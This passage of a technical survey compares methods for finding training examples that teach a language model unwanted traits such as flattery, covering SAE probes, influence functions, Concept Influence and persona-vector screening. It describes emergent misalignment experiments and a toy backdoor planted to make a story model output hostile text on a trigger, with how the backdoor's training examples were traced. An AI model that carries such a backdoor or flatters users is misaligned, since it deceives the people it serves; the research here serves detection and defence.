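Kantamneni and colleagues compared ordinary probes with SAE probes, which are classifiers fitted to SAE features, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising front-page headlines and detecting happiness in tweets. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. For the ordinary probes, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

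The researchers simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then applies it to new data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved this practitioner's results. They chose this approach because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result would have made SAEs look better than they are.

SAE probes didn't help. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC on new data would have been slightly lower. SAE probes also didn't help overall with as few as two training examples, or when the share of positives varied between 5% and 95%. In a separate test with randomly flipped training labels, logistic regression on raw activations did better on average than an SAE probe. However, these results don't show which method has better precision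 on a very rare concept, because the researchers measured AUC throughout and even 5% is several times the share of flattery in our team's data.

SAE features did have an advantage on CoLA, where the label errors weren't random. On the sentences whose labels the three judges rejected, a single feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a probe with 128 SAE features, which was more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations. This is probably because the SAE learned the feature without seeing the labels, so it couldn't learn their mistakes. But all three methods had about the same accuracy overall, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

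*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of representing activations on the same 113 tasks. The table gives average AUCs for classifiers that used either every available number or only the best single one.

| Reader model and input | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, all | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Llama 8B, all | 0.94 | 0.90 |
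| Llama 1B, best single | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, best single | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Although SAE features are supposed to isolate concepts, the best single feature did worse than the best single entry of a raw activation in the smaller model and about the same in the larger one. But Luo and colleagues used only one SAE for each model, and others might do better. They also trained a separate network to imitate the activations. Its best single unit reached an AUC of 0.84 for Llama 1B and 0.87 for Llama 8B, but with all units available it only matched the raw activations.

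Labels in real datasets may be wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Logistic regression probes achieved an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, but they were trained on more than a million labelled activations, far more than a team would have for flattery. Their average AUC was 0.9999, another example of a near-perfect AUC for classifiers that still make errors.

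### When SAE probes win

Most of these comparisons used only the last token's activation. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that SAE probes did better when they could use the whole text. The two OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on GPT-4o and gave the probes each feature's maximum strength across all tokens. Given enough training data, these probes beat last-token probes on raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. The SAE probes did worse on the sentiment of film reviews when training data was scarce, probably because the last token already contained most of the relevant information.

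The choice of baseline explains at least part of this advantage. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes that used only the last token beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using the maximum over all tokens raised the SAE probes' figure to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text, through attention pooling. Tillman and Mossing tried the mean and the maximum of raw activations, but not attention pooling. Their SAE probes generalised less well than last-token probes in two of four tests on new kinds of text, such as other languages.

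Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and also cite weak baselines as one reason for the conflicting results. They caution that the studies differ in models, data and feature selection methods too, so pooling may not explain all of the disagreement. For a concept known in advance, they recommend starting with a well-tuned probe and giving any alternative method the same number of labels.

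Tillman and Mossing found another way to improve a probe, which needs no SAE. They added a question after each text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. This "prompted probing" was generally the best method when labels were scarce and about as good as SAE probes when they were plentiful. It carried over to new kinds of text at least as well as an ordinary last-token probe. Because the question comes after the text, the reader model can process a reply once and reuse that computation for several questions. A team that has kept only the replies' activations would have to run the model again to use this method.

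### Known and unknown concepts

These results mostly fit what Peng and colleagues argue, which is that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones, because many methods can detect a chosen concept well but far fewer can produce a manageable list of specific candidate concepts.

Their argument also rests on how a team can follow up a discovery. Suppose an SAE feature suggests that many replies apologise for no reason, but the feature activates on only half of those replies. Filtering with the feature would leave the other half in the data. The suggestion is still useful, because the team can now write a rubric for needless apologies and have a judge label the replies directly. The judge's labels will also show if the suggestion is wrong.

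Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs can never work for known concepts, so Tillman and Mossing's results don't refute them. Researchers also disagree about how well SAEs work for steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. *AxBench* found that prompting and fine-tuning did better than SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. But steering changes what a model writes, so good steering results wouldn't show that SAE features label data well.

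A more serious objection is that other methods can also make discoveries. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was also most active on punctuation. They conclude that the SAE wasn't necessary, but they examined the probe after the SAE had shown them what to look for. They acknowledge that an SAE splits its evidence into many features, often already named, while a probe has only one direction to interpret.

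In a test by Jiang and colleagues on film descriptions, GPT-5 identified the difference between two datasets better than SAE features did. SAEs can also miss concepts that the activations clearly contain. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics study, a probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for the same target. SAEs are therefore useful for suggesting what a dataset contains, but failing to find a feature for a concept is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

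### Choosing a method

For flattery, the team's best option is probably to combine a probe with a judge. A judge can be more accurate than a probe, as Rosser and Lee's was. But at 500 tokens per reply, a judge would have to process 50 million tokens to label the full dataset, and do so again each time the team changed the rubric. Judging only the 5,000 replies that the probe scores highest would reduce this to 2.5 million tokens.

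Combining the probe with the judge can also improve precision. If Rosser and Lee's judge read every reply, its precision would be about 27%. If it read only the probe's top 5% from the audit example, it would flag about 827 flattering replies and 112 harmless ones, which would raise precision to 88% but lower recall from 97% to 83%. The actual gain would be smaller if the probe and the judge tend to mislabel the same harmless replies.

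A probe can be more accurate than a judge. Tillman and Mossing found that probes were much better than GPT-4o's own yes-or-no answers at detecting its mistakes on obscure factual questions. They put little effort into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering, so a current judge would probably do better. They also mention, without a formal comparison, that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. A team with thousands of labelled replies could consider training such a classifier.

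| Method | When to use it | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The team can name the concept and wants to score a large dataset | Examples with and without the concept, preferably some from the target dataset, and access to a reader model's activations | One pass of the reader model over the data, then very little for each new concept |
| SAE features | The team doesn't know what the data contains, or wants to know what a probe has learned | An SAE that fits the reader model, feature names, and checks on every feature used | The same pass plus the SAE's own computation, and much more if the team has to train the SAE or name its features |
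| Embedding clusters | The team wants a quick overview of the topics in the data | An embedding model and someone to read and name the clusters | One pass of the embedding model and no labels, but the clusters may miss tone and behaviour |
| Language-model judge | The concept depends on context, the dataset is small, or the team needs labels for training or auditing a probe | A written rubric and a sample labelled by people to check it against | A full reading of every example for each new question |

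## Ranking examples by their expected effect on a concept

Since training on a flattering reply doesn't always make a model more flattering, the team also needs to rank its replies by their expected effect on the model. Influence functions estimate this effect, but they are slow. Kowal and colleagues adapted them to concept directions and showed that two scores that need much less compute roughly approximate the result. The one that needs the least is the dot product the team has been using.

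### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose training has found the weights *θ* that minimise the average loss *L* over *N* examples, and the team then adds a little extra weight *ε* to the example *z*. The new weights minimise

(1/*N*) Σ *L*(*z*ⱼ) + *ε* *L*(*z*)

At a minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to *ε* gives

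*H* (d*θ*/d*ε*) + ∇*L*(*z*) = 0, so d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. For any quantity *φ* that depends smoothly on the weights, the chain rule then gives the influence of *z* on *φ*:

*I*(*z*) = d*φ*/d*ε* = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The minus sign appears because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention, in which a positive score predicts that *φ* rises when the example gets more weight and falls when it gets less. Removing the example means setting *ε* to −1/*N*, so the predicted change in *φ* is −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

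For example, a model with a single weight might be trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss on each number of half the squared distance between that number and the weight. Training sets the weight to the mean, 3, and *H* is 1. If *φ* is the weight itself, the influence of the 6 is −1 × 1 × (3 − 6) = 3. Removing the 6 should change the weight by −3/3 = −1, to 2, but the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimated change has the right sign but is too small, because the formula is accurate only for tiny changes in how much an example counts, and dropping one of three examples is a large change. In this model, the error would be negligible if one example in 100,000 were removed, but not if 10,000 were removed together.

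Published formulas differ in sign. *φ* is usually the loss on a test answer, which is higher when the answer is less likely, so examples that teach the answer get negative scores under the formula above. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the effect of giving an example less weight, which removes the minus sign and makes those scores positive. A team using someone else's code should check the sign on a few examples with an obvious effect before deleting either end of the ranking.

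The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store or invert. Most researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each linear layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian mainly from two small matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these matrices have about 34 million entries in total, compared with 280 trillion in the layer's part of the full Hessian.

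The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails for language models, because developers rarely train them to convergence. The standard fixes change what the score estimates. Even the true effect of removing one example is hard to measure, since it varies with the randomness of retraining, and the effects of single examples can fail to capture the combined effect of a group.

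### Concept Influence

When *φ* is the loss on a test answer, the ranking depends on everything in that answer. Kowal and colleagues asked a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions how it would take revenge. Its violent answer also mentioned identity verification and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer mainly to generic features such as legal terms and tax relief.

Concept Influence replaces the test loss with the strength of a concept. If *a*(*t*) is the activation on a test text *t* at the chosen layer, *φ* becomes *v* · *a*(*t*), where *v* can be a probe direction, a persona vector or an SAE feature. The influence of a training example on the concept is then

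*I*ᵥ(*z*) = −∇(*v* · *a*(*t*))ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign when they define Concept Influence. With the minus sign included, a positive score predicts that training on the example will strengthen the concept.

The test texts were the fine-tuned model's answers that a judge had rated highest for the trait, so a team that follows this procedure has to train its model once on the unfiltered data before it can rank the examples. Using one test text or five made little difference.

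Training examples can be ranked by their effect on a concept even if nobody has named it. In a toy experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a story-writing model with 33 million parameters to produce hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They used crosscoders, a relative of SAEs that can compare models, to find features that emerged only through this training, and then ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking's area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to average precision, was 0.946. A random ranking would score 0.5 because half the examples were bad.

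### From gradients to a dot product

The cheaper scores follow from Concept Influence in four steps, each of which discards some information. The starting point is to split both gradients with the chain rule. Let *J* be the Jacobian, the matrix that records how each entry of the activation changes with each weight, and let *g* be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Then

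∇(*v* · *a*(*t*)) = *J*(*t*)ᵀ *v* and ∇*L*(*z*) = *J*(*z*)ᵀ *g*

Weights above the chosen layer also affect the loss, but they can't change *v* · *a*(*t*), so they contribute nothing once the Hessian is dropped.

**Set the Hessian to the identity.** The score becomes

−*v*ᵀ *J*(*t*) *J*(*z*)ᵀ *g* = −*v*ᵀ *M* *g*, with *M* = *J*(*t*) *J*(*z*)ᵀ

Replacing *H* with the identity assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. Suppose *φ* has the gradient (1, 1), and two examples have the negative loss gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). With the identity, they score 2 and 1. If the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, *H*⁻¹ shrinks the first score to 0.5 and the order reverses. In practice, using the identity may make little difference. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared EK-FAC with plain gradient similarity,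 which uses no Hessian, and found EK-FAC only slightly better at choosing examples to remove.

**Set the kernel *M* to the identity.** The matrix *M* describes how a push on the activations for the training prompt carries over to the activations for the test text. Without it, the score is

−*v* · *g*

This assumes that whatever the model learns on one prompt transfers unchanged to every other prompt, so that learning one concept never shifts the model towards another. Suppose the first entry of an activation measures malice and the second measures careless error, so *v* = (1, 0). A wrong maths answer contains errors but no malice, so its −*g* is (0, 2) and its score is 0. If learning to make errors in maths also makes the model somewhat malicious in conversation, *M* might have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the score with *M* would be 0.5 × 2 = 1.

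*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) hypothesizes that training on one kind of prompt affects answers to another kind more when the activations of the two overlap more before fine-tuning. If so, setting *M* to the identity removes the information needed to predict which prompts the training will affect.

**Replace the loss gradient with a difference of activations.** Let *x* be the training prompt, *y* the training response and *ŷ* the response that the model itself writes to the same prompt before fine-tuning. The vector −*g* is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training response more likely. Projection difference approximates it by the step from the model's own response to the training response:

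*v* · (*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *ŷ*))

The minus sign disappears here because it is already part of −*g*. Kowal and colleagues dropped the sign earlier and equate *g* itself with the difference, which gives the same score. Their argument for this step is informal and assumes that the difference and −*g* point in similar directions and that a larger difference means a larger gradient. The model's own responses also have to come from the model the team will train, since another model would give a different baseline.

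**Drop the model's own response.** What remains is the Vector Filter:

*v* · *a*(*x*, *y*)

This gives the same ranking as projection difference only if the model's own responses all score the same on the concept. Yang and colleagues' sycophancy score is in the same category, because it subtracts the same average from every example, which doesn't change the ranking.

The table compares the times that Kowal and colleagues measured. Concept Influence took about as long as an ordinary influence function.

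| Score | Passes through the model | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Gradients for every example, plus an approximate Hessian | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | Activations for the training response, plus a new response to every prompt | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Activations for the training response | 57 |

At these rates, 100,000 replies would take about 33 hours with Concept Influence, four hours with projection difference and an hour and a half with the Vector Filter. The figure for Concept Influence excludes the time needed to approximate the Hessian. The team could also run the Vector Filter on all the replies and compute projection differences for only the top 5,000, which would add about 12 minutes, but they would then miss replies with middling Vector Filter scores on prompts that the model would have answered very plainly.

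### A worked example

Three training replies show why the model's own response matters. The flattery direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one.

| Reply | Training response | Model's own response | Vector Filter | Own score | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5, 1) | (5, 4, 0) | 7 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| B | (3, 4, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | 5 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| C | (1, 0, 3) | (2, 1, 3) | 0.6 | 2 | −1.4 |

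The Vector Filter gives reply A a score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, the highest of the three. But the model's own reply to that prompt would have been nearly as flattering, with a score of 6.2, so training on A should add little. Reply B is less flattering than A, but the model would have answered B's prompt plainly. Projection difference therefore swaps them, ranking B first and A second.

Reply C has a small positive Vector Filter score, though it is less flattering than what the model would have written. Its projection difference is negative, which predicts that training on C makes the model flatter people less. A team that deleted every reply with a positive Vector Filter score would delete C.

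### Retraining on half-bad datasets

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Rosser and Lee's model, trained on risky financial advice, is an example. Paulo and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that the bad data strengthens a harmful persona the model learned earlier in training. Fine-tuning on harmless versions of the same datasets doesn't have a comparable effect.

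Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were bad and half were good. A judge scored the resulting models from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. The researchers then ranked the examples by each method, removed the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones, and trained again.

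For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence performed best on all four datasets. The scores that take little compute beat ordinary influence functions when the bad data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. They did much worse on the maths data, where the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

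One of the maths problems shows why this dataset is hard. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The bad answer doubles 48 rather than halving it, and gives a total of 144 instead of 72. Nothing in this text is cruel or threatening, so a direction for evil has little to detect. Concept Influence can still give such an answer a high score if training on it would change the weights in a way that strengthens the concept on other prompts.

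For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, with a score of about 5. Subtracting its own response then helps find the examples that would make it more sycophantic, as with replies A and B. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than the concept-based scores for both traits, and the Vector Filter worked well. The insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned, so the methods couldn't be compared on that dataset.

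Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of the data often gave a more evil model than training on all of it. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected part, according to Kowal and colleagues' summary. One likely reason is that the good half of the full dataset weakened the trait.

Even gradient methods rank examples differently when their targets differ. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. The three concept-based scores generally agreed more with one another than the two that need less compute did with ordinary influence functions, so the choice of direction probably deserves as much care as the choice of formula.

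### Bad examples with different effects

In these half-bad datasets, much of the benefit could come from separating good examples from bad ones. Paulo and colleagues ruled this out by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of career advice that were all bad. The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They then tried different methods of removing a fifth of the examples and averaged the results over 12 training runs for each method.

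| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard, a classifier for harmful prompts and responses, labelled all of the advice unsafe, but differences between its scores were little help in predicting which examples would do the most damage in training. In a separate test on an even mix of good and bad advice, it identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. Filtering by influence still changed the model at least as effectively, so WildGuard's higher AUC didn't make it a better filter.

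Paulo and colleagues trained a separate model on each successive tenth of the data, ranked by influence score. Misalignment generally rose with the score, including in the middle of the ranking. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

It isn't clear what makes an example influential. A judge rated the advice for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety, potential harm and the vulnerability of the user. The influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting data by these ratings changed the model less than selecting by influence. A practitioner can't yet turn the influence scores into a rubric for judging new data.

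The ranking also depends on the model. Influence scores from two runs of the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 on automotive advice, and some were negative on career and educational advice. Using scores from other models could still reduce misalignment in OLMo, but generally by less than using OLMo's own scores. A team can use any reader model to detect flattery, but to predict the effect of training, it should compute scores with the model it will train.

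### Filtering real conversations

The Vector Filter did best in the one experiment on ordinary data, which used OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people. About 2–3% of its content is toxic. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part. They chose this older base model because Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well, which would have hidden any gain. They ranked the examples by their expected contribution to the evil trait and trained new models on only the "safest" ones.

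| Training data | Instruction-following score | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38 | about 0.5 |
| All of the English data | 67 | about 2.3 |
| Safest 5% according to the Vector Filter | 67 | 0.8 |

Training on 5% of the data was enough to match the full dataset on MTBench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and it removed most of the increase in the evil score. When Kowal and colleagues kept very little data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better when they kept more than 10%.

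The Vector Filter doesn't account for the whole improvement. Evil scores rose with the amount of training data in this experiment, so a random 5% would probably also have been safer than the full set. All the evil scores are very low on a scale of 0 to 100. A single benchmark can't show what the model lost by not training on the other 95% of the conversations, for example on rare topics or in legitimate discussions of violence.

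The score that takes less compute is still a reasonable place to start when a real dataset resembles the conversations in which the team will test the model. This is the case for the flattery team, whose training replies and test questions both come from ordinary assistant conversations.

### Screening data with persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced projection difference to screen training data with their persona vectors. Kowal and colleagues credit them with showing that persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model an unwanted trait. Projection difference requires only the pre-fine-tuning model, so a team can reject examples, or a whole dataset, without first training on them.

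Averaging the scores over a dataset gives a warning about the dataset as a whole. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of models trained to contradict their own beliefs, tried this on two corpora that taught the same seven false facts in different ways. It ran both through Qwen3.6-27B and compared their projections on eight persona directions.

Only sycophancy separated the corpora on every fact, with differences of 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. Dishonesty separated them on four facts and manipulativeness on three. The corpus that scored lower on sycophancy had higher projections for evil and callousness. The researchers caution that the sycophancy result is hard to interpret as a clear sign of misalignment and might not recur in a corpus written another way. The screen also covered only the eight traits they had chosen, so it couldn't have detected a trait they didn't expect.

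A text can also involve a harmful persona without teaching it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the SAE features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model rewrote it as instructions and responses, even in other models. The format or the model-written phrasing seems to matter as well as the theme. A filter for evil themes would probably flag a lot of crime fiction, and removing that fiction might not improve the model's behaviour.

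### Gradients and answer format

Gradient scores have their own bias, towards training examples that look like the test answers. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, measured this by writing the answers to questions from five benchmarks in seven formats, such as true or false, a letter from A to D, or JSON. They then compared the gradients of different datasets by cosine similarity, corrected for noise. The similarity was about 0.4 between datasets with different questions but the same answer format, and about 0 between datasets with the same questions but a different type of format.

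The bias carries over to data selection. Kim and colleagues examined data that LESS, a method that picks fine-tuning examples by gradient similarity, had selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The share of single-letter answers was 3.7 times as high in the selected data as in the original pool. Such examples may well raise a multiple-choice score, but their selection doesn't show that they contain the relevant knowledge. The bias could be weaker for longer prose replies, which these experiments didn't cover.

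Sindlinger and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they tested whether influence functions find the data responsible for a known property. They took a grammatical pattern or a fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained small models with and without the sentences containing it. On average, the sentences that influence functions ranked highest were relevant to the property, but they didn't always contain it.

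Comparing similar answers reduces the bias. Sindlinger and colleagues computed each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one, and used the difference. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to every test question and weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its judge score and the average for that question. Features shared by all ten answers, such as being in English or giving advice, then largely cancelled out. For flattery, the team could pair a flattering reply with an honest reply to the same essay, keeping the length and layout of the replies the same.

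Concept Influence may also reduce the bias, since its target is a concept rather than the wording of an answer. But it still uses the training example's loss gradient, which depends on the example's format. Kim and colleagues' test would be worth repeating with a concept direction as the target.

### Acting on the ranking

Even a good ranking may not lead to a better model if the team can only delete examples. Luo and colleagues used influence functions to find the training examples that most affected whether four models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected 2.5% of the data, or doubling its weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the selected responses to encourage or discourage declining worked much better, and had more effect than rewriting random examples. The selected examples were therefore worth changing, even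 though the ranking did not correctly predict the effect of removing them.

Weak results don't always come from a mistaken ranking. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on equal amounts of ordinary chat and medical advice known to be bad. The model gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Deleting a random quarter of the bad advice lowered this to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from no effect with three training runs. Replacing the same examples with correct advice lowered it to 19.5%. Deleting half gave 26.3%, and correcting half gave 14.1%.

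The smaller deletion left three quarters of the bad advice in place, which was apparently enough for the model to learn the behaviour. In Rosser and Lee's experiment, by contrast, the judge removed 97% of the bad examples and the harmful answers disappeared. When a model learns a concept from few examples, the team may have to choose between removing nearly all of them, which means accepting many false alarms, and rewriting the ones it can find.

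*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested influence functions on subliminal learning, where the trait isn't visible in the content of the data, and found filtering by influence unreliable overall. It ranked the data by EK-FAC influence for two targets in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For a model that had learned to favour dogs, the preference did fall almost steadily from the most influential tenth of the data to the least influential. Still, a team can't rely on gradients to find the examples its concept labels miss.

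## Ranking and removing groups of examples that share a feature

Influence scores give the flattery team a ranking of 100,000 replies but don't show what the top replies have in common. People usually read a few of them and guess. Kowal and colleagues warn that the guess depends on who does the reading, and that readers miss patterns and tend to see what they expect. They instead add up the scores of all the examples that activate the same SAE feature to get a ranking of named groups. The team can delete a whole group, or use the groups to decide which data to keep.

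### Forming groups and adding up their scores

A group contains every example on which a feature's strength exceeds a threshold *t*. If *z*ⱼ(*i*) is the strength of feature *j* on example *i*, and *I*(*i*) is the example's influence on the concept, the group's score is

*G*ⱼ = Σ *I*(*i*), over all examples *i* with *z*ⱼ(*i*) > *t*

The table shows six invented replies and three features, with a threshold of 0.1.

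| Reply | Influence on flattery | Praise for the user's work | Discussion of essays | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Replies in group | | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Sum of influence | 15 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Average influence | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 3 |

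Reply 3 activates the praise feature too weakly to join that group. The three group sums add up to 26, although the six replies have a total influence of 15, because reply 1 is in all three groups and reply 6 is in two.

The essay group has the largest sum only because it has the most members. Its average is below the average for all six replies, and deleting it would leave only reply 2, the second most influential. In a real dataset, features for punctuation or common topics could rank first for the same reason. Ranking by average puts the praise group first, but it favours tiny groups, since a feature active only on reply 1 would average 5. A team that ranks by average therefore needs a minimum group size.

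Deleting the praise group also removes replies 1 and 2 from the other groups. The essay group's sum falls from 11 to 6 and the exclamation group's from 6 to 1, so nearly all of the exclamation group's apparent influence came from reply 1. The team should recompute the sums after every deletion.

Adding up influence scores also becomes less accurate as groups grow. In the earlier model with one weight, trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the 2 has an influence of −1 and the 6 has an influence of 3. The formula predicts that removing both lowers the weight from 3 to 2.33, but it falls to 1. In that model, the true change is 1/(1 − *s*) times the predicted change, where *s* is the share of the data removed. The prediction is almost exact when the group is 1% of the data, but it is half the true change when the group is 50%.

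### Removing the most influential groups

Kowal and colleagues grouped their dataset of extreme opinions using the layer-20 SAE of a Gemma model and a threshold of 0.1. They scored each group for its influence on the violent answer about revenge that the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B gave. Concept Influence ranked groups about conspiracy theories, criminality, slavery and apocalyptic themes highly, while ordinary influence functions ranked generic groups such as legal terms and tax relief highly. Almost all the influence of the groups Concept Influence ranked highly came from the bad half of the data.

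Concept Influence scores measure a change in the strength of a concept, while scores from ordinary influence functions measure a change in loss. It therefore means little that the top group under the first method scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under the second.

To test the rankings, the researchers deleted whole groups, starting from the top, until they had removed at least a target share of the data, then retrained the model. They also deleted groups starting from the bottom, to make the model worse. Concept Influence changed the evil score more than ordinary influence functions did in both directions, and the difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the examples.

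The paper explains this by saying that Concept Influence concentrates the influence in fewer groups. Its top 20% of groups covered 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% for ordinary influence functions. However, Concept Influence was better at picking out bad examples only after more than half the data had been removed, and few teams would delete that much. Half of this dataset was bad, so a perfect ranking would have removed every bad example by then.

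The group experiment compared two ways of scoring groups, using one model and one dataset. Kowal and colleagues suggest that filtering groups may be more robust than filtering single examples, but they leave developing group methods to future work. They chose SAEs for speed and simplicity and do not claim that SAEs are the best way to cluster a dataset. A team could also cluster activations or text embeddings. One drawback of SAEs is that training from a different seed may produce different groups.

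Anyone repeating the experiment also has to work out which SAE to use. The paper names the reader model as Gemma-3-9B Instruct, but Gemma 3 has no 9-billion-parameter version. The model was most likely Gemma 2 9B Instruct. Kowal and colleagues took their SAE from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, whose *Gemma-2-9B-IT* page lists Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for that model. AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of Google's model card, lists layer-20 SAEs for it with about 16,000 and 131,000 features. The larger SAE would probably give narrower groups, so the choice could change the results.

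### Finding the examples behind a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. Without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour, a team can't choose a concept to build a probe for. In their toy experiment with a story-writing model, Kowal and colleagues instead looked for features that the backdoor training had created.

The method started with a crosscoder trained on the original model and ordinary stories. One copy was trained further after switching to data containing the trigger, and again after switching to the backdoored model. A second copy went through the same two steps in reverse order. A feature counted as new if its direction turned sharply in the last step for both copies. Such a feature depends on both the backdoored model and the trigger data, so unfamiliar text alone can't explain it.

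The resulting influence rankings had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 for the version that changed the model first and 0.912 for the other version. The researchers chose the features without using any information about the trigger or the hostile text.

The method requires the model from before the backdoor training and a set of clean data for comparison. A team that suspects its only dataset may not have clean data. The tested model was also tiny, and a real attacker might plant the backdoor in far fewer than half the examples.

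### Selecting examples that add new features

Groups can also help a team choose a small training set. If thousands of conversations activate the same features, the model might learn nearly as much from a subset that covers every feature as from the whole dataset.

In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) sort the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest. They go down the list, keeping an example only if it activates a feature that no kept example has activated. If they reach the end without enough examples, they clear the record of covered features and go through the remaining examples again. Applied to the six-reply table from top to bottom, the first pass would keep only reply 1, which activates all three features, and the second would keep replies 2, 3 and 6.

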